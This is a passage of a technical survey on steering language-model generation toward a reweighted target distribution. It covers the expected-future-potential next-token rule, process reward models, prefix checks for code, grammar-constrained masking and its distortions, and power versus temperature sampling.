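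*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. Nikulkov trained reward models from seven base models on 90 per cent of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. Models with standard training ranked finished responses correctly in 84 to 94 per cent of pairs, but their accuracy was 48 to 60 per cent when given only the first half of each response. He then trained the same base models with two additional terms in the loss, one penalising the difference between the output at each token and the final score, and the other penalising the difference between outputs at neighbouring tokens.

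| Base model | Finished responses, standard training | First halves, standard training | First halves, additional terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on finished responses changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. On these pairs, then, the first halves often contained enough information to predict well which response was better, and standard training had left most of that information unused. This supports what Rashid and colleagues say about reward models trained in the ordinary way. It also rules out a stronger reading of the argument, that a prefix is uninformative because the potential is defined only on complete responses.

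*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports some contrary evidence. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses correlated with its final scores, and the correlation grew steadily with length. Some of this growth is automatic, because a longer prefix shares more text with the finished response, and at full length the two scores are the same. Some prompts may also get low scores from beginning to end. That would produce a correlation across prompts even if the scores didn't help choose between two continuations of the same prompt, which is the comparison that Nikulkov and Xie and colleagues tested.

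Rashid and colleagues also tested how this affects generated text. They trained a reward model on pairs of prefixes, giving each prefix the label of the response it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between two scores gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the preferred response, so this score is also a forecast. They then generated text with the new reward model and with ARGS, and scored the finished responses with a separate reward model.

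On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was −0.11 for ordinary sampling from the base model, 1.57 for ARGS and 2.36 for the new method. A reward model trained only on finished responses was therefore still useful on prefixes. Part of the new method's lead came from sampling tokens, whereas ARGS takes the highest-scoring one. When both methods took the highest-scoring token, the rewards were 1.57 for ARGS and 2.06 for the new method, with standard errors of about 0.2. In the same comparison on dialogues, both methods had an average reward of −0.97. On translation from English to German, ARGS lowered a standard quality score from 31.7 to 29.4 and the new method raised it to 33.2, but the margins of error were about 3.5. Training on prefixes helped most clearly with summaries, and the other comparisons are consistent with the theorem but add little support for it.

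In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and choose its weight so that the average harm stays within a limit. They claim this result only for the target distribution over complete responses, and describe it as a heuristic for methods that apply the combined score to prefixes.

### What process reward labels measure

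A process reward model scores a partial solution after each reasoning step. Whether this contradicts the claim that only finished text has a score depends on what the model's training labels measure.

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the score after a step is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. This probability can't be observed directly, so developers estimate it by having a model complete the partial solution several times and counting the correct final answers. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, likewise treat a process reward model as an estimate of the average final reward under the base model. For mathematics, that reward is a hard potential on the whole response. The label for a partial solution therefore summarises checks made only on finished responses.

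In the toy model, the correct label for the prefix A is 0.1. If we estimate the label from eight sampled continuations, all eight fail 43 per cent of the time, and A is then labelled 0 even though it can succeed.

Such a label also depends on which model continues the prefix. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the value of a prefix relative to a particular continuation policy. If a stronger model could reach a good result from approach A 60 per cent of the time, the label for A would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 even though the prefix is unchanged. Nikulkov also distinguishes the expected outcome from the intrinsic quality of the text so far.

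Other labels do describe the text so far. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses process supervision in reinforcement learning and, in its simplest version, rewards every token before the first incorrect step. This label can be higher or lower than the forecast. Choosing approach A is not an error, so it would earn full credit despite a 90 per cent chance of failure. A proof would lose credit for an error that its author is about to notice, even if it is likely to succeed. The simplest version improved on earlier training methods, but it also encouraged models to inflate the number of reasoning steps. Not rewarding the last part of the correct stretch reduced this inflation and improved the results further.

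The third premise is therefore too strong. A count of correct steps and the log-probability under the base model are both numbers attached to a prefix, and neither is a forecast. They serve as forecasts only when a sampler uses them in place of the final score, and a number that describes the prefix accurately may then predict the final score poorly.

The difference also complicates comparisons between process reward models. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's method scored 44.9 on average, and a model trained on step labels scored 78.3. The model trained on step labels had 72 billion parameters and Nikulkov's had 8 billion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The task is also closer to predicting step labels than to forecasting the final outcome.

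In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. His reward model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the following numbers turned out correct. A judge that accepts only the exact list would reject the response even if every later number were correct, unless the response corrected itself. The reward model learned graded preferences, under which a list with one error can be better than a list with several. Nikulkov also checked the scores and found that they only approximate the expected final reward.

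### Potentials on partial code

The case for scoring prefixes directly is strongest for programs. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) define potentials on both partial and complete sequences. Their one condition is that if a prefix has potential 0, every extension of it must also have potential 0.

The condition keeps the sampler from losing good responses. A sampler drops a prefix with potential 0 and never visits its extensions, so any extension with a positive potential would be missing from the output, and no later correction could restore it. Giving 0 to every program that does not yet compile would violate the condition, since working programs have beginnings that do not compile. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* calls a check that meets this requirement "sound" and notes that learned value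 or reward models are generally not guaranteed to meet it. A forecast of 0.02 may justify spending effort on other prefixes, but rounding it down to 0 can eliminate a correct solution.

Loula and colleagues' checks qualify for different reasons.

| Task | Check on the unfinished text | Why a failure is final |
|---|---|---|
| Python for data science | Run the completed statements on a test case | Python has already executed the failing statement before it reaches later ones |
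| Database queries in SQL | Check that each column belongs to a table in the query | The column name stays in the query |
| Goals for a planning problem | Simulate a known correct plan and compare the result with the goal so far | Adding conditions to the goal cannot make a false condition true |
| Molecules in SMILES notation | Test whether the string can begin a valid molecule | An impossible beginning has no valid ending |

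For Python, they cut the program back to its last complete statement and run what remains. This makes a partial program executable, but a statement that looks complete may not be. For example, a loop might run twice and remove an item each time from a list that contains only one. The second removal raises an error, so the loop appears to fail. But if the next line belongs to the loop and ends it after the first round, the error never occurs. The check is sound only if no later line can become part of the statements it runs.

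The reason for waiting is different with the SQL check. A query can select the column T2.name before it states which table T2 stands for, and until then the check cannot determine whether the column exists. SMILES strings can also look wrong before they are finished. The string C1CC describes no molecule because it opens a ring without closing it, but adding the character 1 completes the ring. A validator for prefixes must therefore accept C1CC, even though a validator for finished molecules would reject it.

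Loula and colleagues point out that the choice of partial scores does not change the target distribution, as long as the condition on zeros holds. The partial scores direct effort towards promising prefixes, which helps only to the extent that failures show up early. With ten programs in parallel, using the checks during generation instead of only at the end raised accuracy on the Python tasks from 34.6 to 40.7 per cent. It made almost no difference for SQL, where accuracy went from 61.8 to 62.0 per cent.

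### What the model adds to the judge

A second example from Botta and colleagues shows how much a prefix's value depends on the model as well as the judge. The judge again accepts bit strings with an even number of ones, but the model is no longer a fair coin. It chooses all bits except the last at random and compares them with a hidden string. If they match, it chooses the last bit to make the number of ones even; otherwise, it makes the number odd. With four bits and the hidden string 101, the only acceptable response the model can write is 1010.

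| Prefix | Chance of acceptance, fair-coin model | Chance of acceptance, hidden-string model |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 1/2 | 1 |

Both columns use the same judge and prefixes. Under the fair-coin model, all proper prefixes are equally good, while under the hidden-string model the first bit can already rule out success. Whether a prefix has settled the verdict also depends on which continuations the model can generate.

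The potential alone determines a prefix's score only if every response the model can still write from that prefix has the same potential. For all other prefixes, the potential and the base model together determine the expected score exactly, but finding it can require a lot of computation. In the 20-bit case, the hidden string has 19 bits, so a program that can only query the model must search among 524,288 candidates. Botta and colleagues state that the expected number of queries is at least this large. A search in random order needs about half as many on average, but the number still doubles with each additional bit.

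## The expected future potential and the exact next-token rule

The target distribution assigns a probability to every complete response. As with the base model, the probability of a prefix is the total probability of the responses that extend it. These prefix probabilities are enough to sample from the target left to right, because the probability of a next token is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix without it.

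### Deriving the rule

Let x be a prefix and xt be x followed by the token t, which may be the end token. All sums below run over the complete responses y that extend x, and p0(y | x) is the probability that the base model continues x into y.

π(x) = Σ π(y)

π(x) = Σ p0(y) φ(y) / Z

π(x) = Σ p0(x) p0(y | x) φ(y) / Z

π(x) = (p0(x) / Z) × Σ p0(y | x) φ(y)

The second line inserts the definition of the target. The third splits the probability of each response into the part up to x and the part after it, and the fourth takes out the factors that all these responses share. The sum that remains is the expected future potential,

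V(x) = Σ p0(y | x) φ(y)

It is the average potential of the responses that the base model would write from x. Zhao and colleagues call it the optimal twist function, and Rohatgi and colleagues call it the value function. The target probability of a prefix is therefore π(x) = p0(x) V(x) / Z. Dividing this expression for xt by the one for x gives the next-token rule:

π(t | x) = p0(t | x) × V(xt) / V(x)

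Z cancels out of the rule. The rule raises a token's probability if adding the token increases the expected potential, and lowers it if adding the token decreases the expected potential. The ratio is undefined when V(x) is zero, but a sampler that follows the rule never reaches such a prefix.

For the empty prefix, V is the average potential over responses sampled from the base model, so V(empty) = Z. A complete response has nothing left to average over, so V(y) = φ(y). These two values confirm that the rule is exact. Multiplying the rule over all the tokens of a response gives p0(y) times a product of ratios of successive V values. The intermediate values cancel, leaving p0(y) V(y) / V(empty) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z, which is the target.

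The sum over continuations is also why Zhao and colleagues call the target non-causal. A causal computation uses only the tokens so far, but V(x) is defined as a sum over every possible continuation, and there are usually far too many to add up.

In the toy model, the sum has two terms for each first token. With the hard potential, V(A) = 0.1, V(B) = 0.9 and V(empty) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

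| Choice | Base probability | V before and after, hard | New probability, hard | V before and after, soft | New probability, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as first token | 0.8 | 0.26, 0.1 | 0.308 | 3.08, 1.8 | 0.468 |
| B as first token | 0.2 | 0.26, 0.9 | 0.692 | 3.08, 8.2 | 0.532 |
| Good ending after A | 0.1 | 0.1, 1 | 1 | 1.8, 9 | 0.5 |
| Good ending after B | 0.9 | 0.9, 1 | 1 | 8.2, 9 | 0.988 |

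Multiplying the probabilities along each path reproduces the targets calculated earlier. For example, under the soft potential, "A, good" has probability 0.468 × 0.5 = 0.234.

### Working backwards

V also satisfies a recursion. The base model's continuations of x divide into groups according to their next token, so the average over all of them is the average of the group averages:

V(x) = Σ p0(t | x) V(xt), summed over all tokens t

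V(x) is the average of V(xt) over next tokens t drawn from the base model. This recursion guarantees that the probabilities in the next-token rule add up to one. It also means that a sampler doesn't need V(x). It can multiply p0(t | x) by V(xt) for every candidate token and divide by the total. Because of this division, only the ratios between the candidates' V(xt) values affect the result.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example where the recursion has a closed solution. The base model writes a fixed number of letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the potential is 1 if the text contains no c and 0 otherwise. V is (2/3)ⁿ for a text with no c so far, where n is the number of letters still to come, and 0 once a c appears. The rule therefore raises the probabilities of a and b from 1/3 to 1/2 each and lowers that of c to 0. For 100 letters, Z is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸,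 so drawing whole texts from the base model until one has no c would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, while the rule produces such a text in one.

In the parity example with fair coins, by contrast, V stays at one half until the last bit, so the rule keeps the earlier bits' probabilities unchanged and gives the correct last bit probability one. Exact sampling is easy here even though no early token carries information about success.

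For a potential of the form φ = exp(r/β), taking logarithms turns the recursion into an equation that is standard in reinforcement learning. Let W(x) = β log V(x). Then

W(x) = β log Σ p0(t | x) exp(W(xt)/β)

and W(y) = r(y) for a complete response. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it. This one is "soft" because the right-hand side lies between an average and a maximum. For very large β it approaches the average reward under the base model, and as β shrinks to zero it approaches the highest reward that any continuation can reach.

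W(x) is also the highest value of the penalised objective J (average reward minus β times the KL divergence) that any system can achieve starting from x. In the toy model, with reward 1 for a good ending and β = 0.455, W(A) is 0.268 and W(B) is 0.958. After A, the best system ends well half of the time, so its average reward is 0.5. Subtracting the penalty of 0.232 for departing from the base model gives W(A) = 0.268. For the empty prefix, W is 0.512, the maximum of J found earlier.

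Zhao and colleagues point out that V can therefore be read in two ways in reinforcement learning. If φ is the reward, V evaluates a fixed policy, the base model, and involves no optimisation. If r is the reward and departures from the base model are penalised, the logarithm of V describes the optimal policy. In principle, one can thus find the optimum of the penalised problem by sampling responses from the base model and averaging φ over them.

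### The same prefix under another model

As the hidden-string example showed, V for a prefix depends on the base model as well as the judge, so the next-token rule does too. Suppose a second base model chooses A and B with the same probabilities as the first, but ends well after A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. V is then 0.9 for A, for B and for the empty prefix, so the rule leaves the probability of A at 0.8, whereas with the original model it gave 0.308. A table of V values for one model is therefore generally wrong for another, including a fine-tuned version of the same model.

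A's bad continuations lower its probability under the rule for the hard potential, even though a sampler that follows the rule never writes them. The target fixes the share of responses that begin with A, and this share depends on how much probability the base model gives to good responses of each kind. Good responses that begin with A have probability 0.08, and those that begin with B have probability 0.18.

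When V is estimated by sampling, the continuations therefore have to come from the base model, as Zhao and colleagues note in their discussion of ways to learn V. If they came from the steered sampler, A and B would both have a success rate of 1, and a rule built on these numbers would put A back at 0.8.

### Best outcomes and possible outcomes

Two other numbers are easy to confuse with V. One is the highest potential any continuation of the prefix can reach. Rohatgi and colleagues warn about this confusion in a footnote, because "optimal value function" would normally mean the maximum. The other is completability, the idealised prefix test from the previous section, which is 1 if some continuation has a positive potential and 0 otherwise. These two numbers are equal when the potential is hard.

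In the toy model, both A and B can lead to a good ending, so both have the value 1. With this value in place of V, the first token keeps its base probabilities and the ending is always good, so every response satisfies the judge. But "A, good" has probability 0.8 and "B, good" has probability 0.2, while the target probabilities are 0.308 and 0.692. The total variation distance from the target is 0.49.

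With soft potentials, ranking two prefixes by their maximum future potential can even reverse their order. Suppose prefix X leads to a potential of 100 once in a thousand continuations and to 0 otherwise, while every continuation of Y has potential 1. The maximum is 100 for X and 1 for Y, but V is 0.1 for X and 1 for Y. If the base model reaches the two prefixes equally often, responses that begin with Y are therefore ten times as likely under the target as those that begin with X. The maximum would be more suitable for finding the single highest-scoring response, given enough compute to search for it.

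*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap between completability and V with the requirement that a sentence end in "in the park". A program called guidance, which only removes tokens that would make the requirement impossible, produced a fragment about something "heavily secured" and then attached the phrase without a space. Almost any beginning can still end in those words, so the test has no effect until the last few tokens, when it forces the phrase onto whatever text came before. The paper's own system, Ctrl-G, estimates how likely each token is to lead to the required ending, and it wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

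V is zero exactly when the base model cannot extend the prefix to any response with a positive potential. A correct test for completability therefore identifies every zero of V, but it does not help compare the remaining prefixes.

### What a next-token model can represent

The rule implies that every target has an ordinary next-token model that samples from it exactly, from left to right, with no search and no judge. Its logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities, are log p0(t | x) + log V(xt).

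*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) develops this as an equivalence between two families of models. An autoregressive model makes the next-token probabilities sum to one at every step. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score, exponentiates it and divides once by the total over all sequences. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already compared the two as local and global normalisation. The target π is an energy-based model with the score log p0(y) + log φ(y).

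Blondel and colleagues prove that, for responses of limited length, the chain rule gives a one-to-one correspondence between distributions over complete sequences and next-token models. Their proof requires every sequence to have positive probability. With a hard potential, an exact next-token model still exists but is not unique, because its next-token probabilities can take any values after a prefix that it never reaches.

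Computing sequence scores from a next-token model takes work proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, but computing the next-token model from sequence scores takes work that grows exponentially with the length, because it requires V. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same sum over all possible continuations as no easier to compute than Z, and autoregressive models as networks that learn the sum directly instead of computing it.

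The equivalence therefore shows that a suitable model exists, but not that anyone can find it. In the hidden-string example, the exact next-token model for the target writes one particular string. 20 stored bits fully describe this model, but finding them takes a very long search.

The equivalence holds for tables with an entry for every possible prefix, and no network contains such a table. For networks, Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the target by 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum length. To guarantee a total variation below 0.1 at 1,000 tokens using this bound and Pinsker's inequality, every logit would have to be accurate to within 0.00001. The bound is worst-case, so the true distance may be much smaller. They also cite a theorem that some Transformer can reach any given accuracy, though its internal vectors must get longer as the vocabulary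 grows.

The experiments used synthetic languages small enough to compute the total over all sequences. A next-token Transformer and an energy-based Transformer that reads the whole sequence at once reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. Both learned from examples drawn from the distribution they were meant to model. With such examples, next-token training absorbs V into the logits, so V doesn't have to be calculated separately. For a reweighted model, however, there are no examples from the target distribution to train on.

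Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and makes models fail at planning. Blondel and colleagues use the result to reply that if the best possible next-token model already contains V, the objective is not at fault, and failures must come from the difficulty of reaching its minimum. This is correct about the minimum, but it does not resolve much of the practical complaint. As they acknowledge, the network has to compute a possibly complicated function of all futures from the past alone, and their theorem does not show how much harder this is than scoring a finished text.

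### When V can be computed

The recursion takes a lot of computation because a language model treats every prefix as a separate case. If many prefixes have the same future, a program can calculate V once for the whole group. In the parity example, the prefixes of each length fall into only two groups, those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number, so 20 bits require about 40 values instead of two million.

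Grouping requires that both the judge and the model depend on only a small amount of information about the text so far. Many judges meet this requirement, including those that are finite automata. A finite automaton reads a text token by token, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the text if the final state is in a chosen set. Zhang, Kung and colleagues use the requirement that "gets cold" appear somewhere. An automaton can check this with three states: the phrase has appeared, the last token was "gets", or neither.

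Suppose a model writes "gets" with probability 0.1, "cold" with probability 0.1 and something else with probability 0.8, regardless of context. Working backwards from the end gives V for each state.

| Tokens still to come | Neither | Last token was "gets" | Phrase has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.119 | 1 |

At the start of a three-token text, the rule raises the probability of "gets" from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.11 / 0.02 = 0.55. Testing only whether the phrase can still be completed would leave the probability at 0.1, since any first token leaves room for the phrase.

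Real language models do not discard earlier tokens in this way. Blondel and colleagues calculate that if a model conditioned on only the last W tokens, and the score split up in the same way, the number of operations would be proportional to the text length T times the vocabulary size to the power W + 1. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, that is 10¹⁰ operations for W = 1 and 10¹⁴ for W = 2. Modern models condition on thousands of tokens.

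In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) get around this by computing V for a simpler model. Their method, GeLaTo, uses a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a limited number of hidden states and samples each token according to the current state. Given that state, what follows doesn't depend on the earlier text. They train the hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model, then compute its exact probability of satisfying the constraint after each candidate token, which stands in for V. They multiply this probability by the language model's next-token probability and rescale the results to sum to 1.

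GeLaTo handles only the constraint that given keywords appear in the text. Ctrl-G extends the method to any constraint that an automaton can express. Ctrl-G's recursion tracks pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state, and the computation for one text is proportional to n × m × h², for n tokens, m transitions in the automaton and h hidden states. A new constraint requires a new automaton but no new training. Any constraint on texts of limited length has an automaton, though it may be enormous. The automaton for a required phrase grows only in proportion to the length of the phrase.

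On CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G and GeLaTo both satisfied every constraint. FUDGE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to estimate V, satisfied 47 per cent. Ctrl-G scored higher than GeLaTo on overlap with human-written sentences, 31.5 against 29.0.

Always satisfying the constraint is weak evidence that V is accurate, because the estimate only has to be zero where the constraint has become impossible. In the toy model, an estimate of 0.5 for both A and B would also produce a good ending every time, but it would leave the probability of A at 0.8. The output matches the target only if the hidden Markov model's chances of success are in the same ratios as the language model's. The 2023 paper justifies combining the models by assuming that fluency and the constraint are independent given the text so far. According to the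 paper, this should hold roughly for a general model, but not for one trained with the keywords in its prompt. For that case, the paper blends the two models' predictions instead, which no longer has the form of the exact rule.

Soft potentials fit the same recursion if they are products of one factor per token, since each factor can enter the sum at its own step. Properties such as style or safety depend on the meaning of the whole text and have no simple automaton. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) applies hidden Markov models to these properties too, computing the expected value of an attribute over the possible continuations. However, a neural toxicity classifier's score depends on the full text and does not split into one factor per token. Computing V exactly by such a recursion therefore requires replacing both the language model and the scoring function with simpler ones.

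## Token-by-token shortcuts that sample a different distribution

Computing V exactly is rarely possible, so many programs replace it with a score they can compute immediately, such as whether a token is allowed. They multiply each next-token probability by this score, rescale the results to sum to one, and draw a token. This generally does not sample from the target distribution, although the procedure resembles the exact next-token rule and its output often satisfies the judge.

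### Local and global normalisation

Let s(xt) be the score that a shortcut gives to the token t after the prefix x. The shortcut's next-token probabilities are

q(t | x) = p0(t | x) s(xt) / N(x)

where the local normaliser N(x) is the sum of p0(t | x) s(xt) over all tokens t. Now take a complete response y and write x0 for the empty prefix, x1 for the first token, and so on up to xn, the whole text before the end token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives

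q(y) = p0(y) S(y) / (N(x0) × N(x1) × … × N(xn))

where S(y) is the product of the scores along the way. Suppose that S(y) equals φ(y), so that the numerator is the same as in the target. The target divides every response by the same Z, but the shortcut divides each response by its own product of local normalisers. Hence

q(y) / π(y) = Z / (N(x0) × N(x1) × … × N(xn))

The shortcut is exact only if this product is the same for every response in the target. Otherwise, it samples responses with a small product too often. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a small N(x) means the shortcut has removed much of the probability at x. Local normalisation moves the removed probability to the other tokens at the same prefix, while global normalisation spreads it over all responses, including those that diverged much earlier.

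The exact rule also normalises at every step, so local normalisation is harmless with the right scores. If s is V, then N(x) equals V(x), and the successive values cancel as before. With other scores, they generally don't cancel.

### Masking impossible tokens

Masking sets a token's probability to zero if no acceptable response can follow it. Every other token scores 1, so S(y) is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other, which is the hard potential. Masking therefore replaces V with completability, and the local normalisers show where the error found earlier in the toy model comes from.

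| Response | Base probability | Product of local normalisers | Masking | Target (Z = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.08 | 1 × 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.308 |
| B, good | 0.18 | 1 × 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.692 |

After A, the mask removes a bad ending with probability 0.9, and "A, good" receives all of it.

Botta and colleagues prove that masking can be inexact even with a perfect test of whether a prefix can be completed. Their program redraws each token until the test accepts it, which gives the same probabilities as masking. In their example, the base model chooses each bit by a fair coin toss, and a string is acceptable if it contains at least one 0. The test accepts every bit before the last, and it rejects a final 1 only if all earlier bits are 1. With three bits, 110 therefore has probability 1/4 and each of the other six acceptable strings has probability 1/8, while the target distribution gives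 all seven probability 1/7.

The example proves that the shortcut can sample a different distribution, but the error is small because the overrepresented string is so rare. The total variation distance is about 0.11 for three bits and about one in a million for 20 bits.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) state in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is correct at a step if and only if V is the same for all allowed tokens. Two earlier examples meet this condition. With fair coins and an even number of ones, V is one half until the last bit. For texts of 100 letters without a c, V is the same after a as after b, and every acceptable text has the same product of normalisers, (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is Z. The base model almost never writes such a text, yet masking samples from exactly the right distribution. The distortion arises when some allowed tokens make success much less likely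 than others, and the rarity of acceptable responses alone does not cause it.

### Grammar constraints

The most common use of masking is to make output follow a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are well formed. Programs use it to produce valid JSON (a data format), database queries or code. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The program then samples only from those tokens.

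Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking can make a model follow its prompt less often. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends with a 1, and without constraints about 90 per cent of its strings did. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-bit string beginning with 1, only 30 per cent of the strings ended with a 1.

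Their illustrative probabilities explain the drop. The model gives 0 and 1 probability 0.45 each as the first token, and the grammar allows both, so masking chooses 0 half of the time. After a 0, the grammar permits only 00000. The model gives each further 0 probability 0.45 and stops after the fifth with probability 10⁻⁸, because the string does not end as the user asked. The whole string has a base probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its local normalisers multiply to about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing the base probability by this product gives one half, the string's probability under masking. At every step after the first, only one token is permitted, so renormalisation raises its probability to 1 however unlikely it was under the model.

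Measurements on other grammars vary widely. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on strings of 16 brackets that must balance and may nest at most three deep. The total variation distance between the masked model's distribution and the target was 0.996, so the two barely overlap. Without a mask, the model wrote a valid string about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Measuring the distance requires listing every valid string, which limits the tests to small languages. Large errors do occur, but these tests don't measure how common they are in everyday use.

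Nie and colleagues also correct a misunderstanding about speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up generation. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in a way that preserves the large model's distribution. This guarantee holds for whatever next-token probabilities the program supplies, so if those probabilities are masked, speculative decoding samples from the masked distribution faster.

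One possible fix is to look one token further ahead. The program scores each candidate by the total probability of the tokens that the grammar would allow after it. In another experiment by Nie and colleagues with the same bracket language, this reduced the distance only from 0.418 to 0.359, and it gave worse results on some JSON formats. Their version saves computation by reusing the current next-token probabilities for the following step, which introduces another error. Even with the correct probabilities, one step of lookahead cannot detect a dead end several tokens away.

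Park and colleagues instead learn from previous samples. Their method, ASAp, starts out the same as masking, because its estimate V̂ is 1 for every prefix that can be completed. After each sample, it works backwards through the sample's prefixes and recomputes their estimates with the recursion for V, using 0 for forbidden tokens and 1 for unexplored ones. If the first sample in the toy model is "A, good", the estimate for A drops to 0.1 while B stays at 1, so the next sample begins with A with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2) = 0.286. Once a sample has also passed through B, the estimate for B drops to 0.9 and the probability of A reaches its correct value, 0.308.

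Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below V and converge to it, but convergence can take very long for real grammars. They drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. A summary measure of the error was 45 per cent lower than under masking for programs that manipulate strings and 57 per cent lower for programs on bit vectors. It was higher for sentence parsing, though that result covers only six problems. On some problems the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method can discount an invalid continuation only after encountering it, and the number of invalid continuations can grow exponentially with length.

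The effect on correctness was mixed too. On one string problem, ASAp wrote a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, ASAp was correct in 69 samples and masking in 363. In the second case, ASAp was still far from its target distribution and masking happened to favour the most likely outcome, so the result is weak evidence of how good samples from the target itself would be.

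A fast exact method for all grammars is unlikely to exist. Nie and colleagues prove that computing V for context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets, is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult search problem. This holds even if the language model ignores context. The backward recursion works for finite automata, which are more restricted. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a sample instead of building an exact one from left to right.

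### Temperature and the power distribution

A potential can also come from the language model itself. For α > 1, the power distribution is

π(y) = p0(y)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of p0(y)^α over all responses y

The power distribution, proportional to p0(y)^α, is the target for the potential φ(y) = p0(y)^(α−1), which makes likely responses even more likely. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) note that it also maximises the penalised objective J if the reward is log p0(y), with α = 1 + 1/β. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed sampling from it to improve reasoning without further training.

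The potential is a product of one factor per token, p0(t | x)^(α−1), and each factor is known as soon as the token is. If a program applies each factor immediately and renormalises, the next-token probabilities become proportional to p0(t | x)^α. This is sampling at temperature 1/α, which multiplies all logits by α before the softmax. It does not sample from the power distribution, and Karan and Du call the belief that it does a common misconception. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature sampling normalises at each token, whereas the power distribution is normalised only once, over complete sequences.

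Another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) gives an example with two tokens. The first token is either a, which has only one possible ending, or b, which has many equally likely endings. With α = 2, a base probability of 0.25 for a, and 81 endings after b, the numbers are as follows.

| First token | Base probability | Endings | Base probability of each response | At temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
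|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.75 | 81 | 0.0093 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Temperature squares the total probabilities of a and b, 0.25 and 0.75, so the odds of a to b are 1 to 9. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete response before adding. The single response that begins with a contributes 0.0625, and the 81 that begin with b contribute about 0.0069 together, so the odds of a to b are 9 to 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.8. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any α > 1, probabilities can be chosen to bring this distance arbitrarily close to 1, still with only two tokens.

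Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the factor that temperature omits. The exact next-token probability is proportional to

p0(t | x)^α × ζ(xt), where ζ(xt) is the sum of p0(rest | xt)^α over all ways to finish the response

The factor ζ is 1 if only one ending is possible, and it shrinks as the model spreads its probability more widely over endings. It is 1 after a and 1/81 after b, and this 81-fold difference accounts for the whole gap between odds of 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. The two rules agree at the last token of a fixed-length text because no text remains after it.

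Tomihari and Sato express the gap using Rényi entropy, a measure of spread defined as log ζ / (1 − α). For two candidate tokens, the odds under the exact rule differ from those under temperature by a factor of e raised to (α − 1) times the difference in entropy between their continuations. In the example, the entropies are 0 and log 81. Relative to temperature, the power distribution therefore favors tokens whose continuations are less spread out. It also favors the end token, because nothing follows it and its ζ is 1, the largest possible value.

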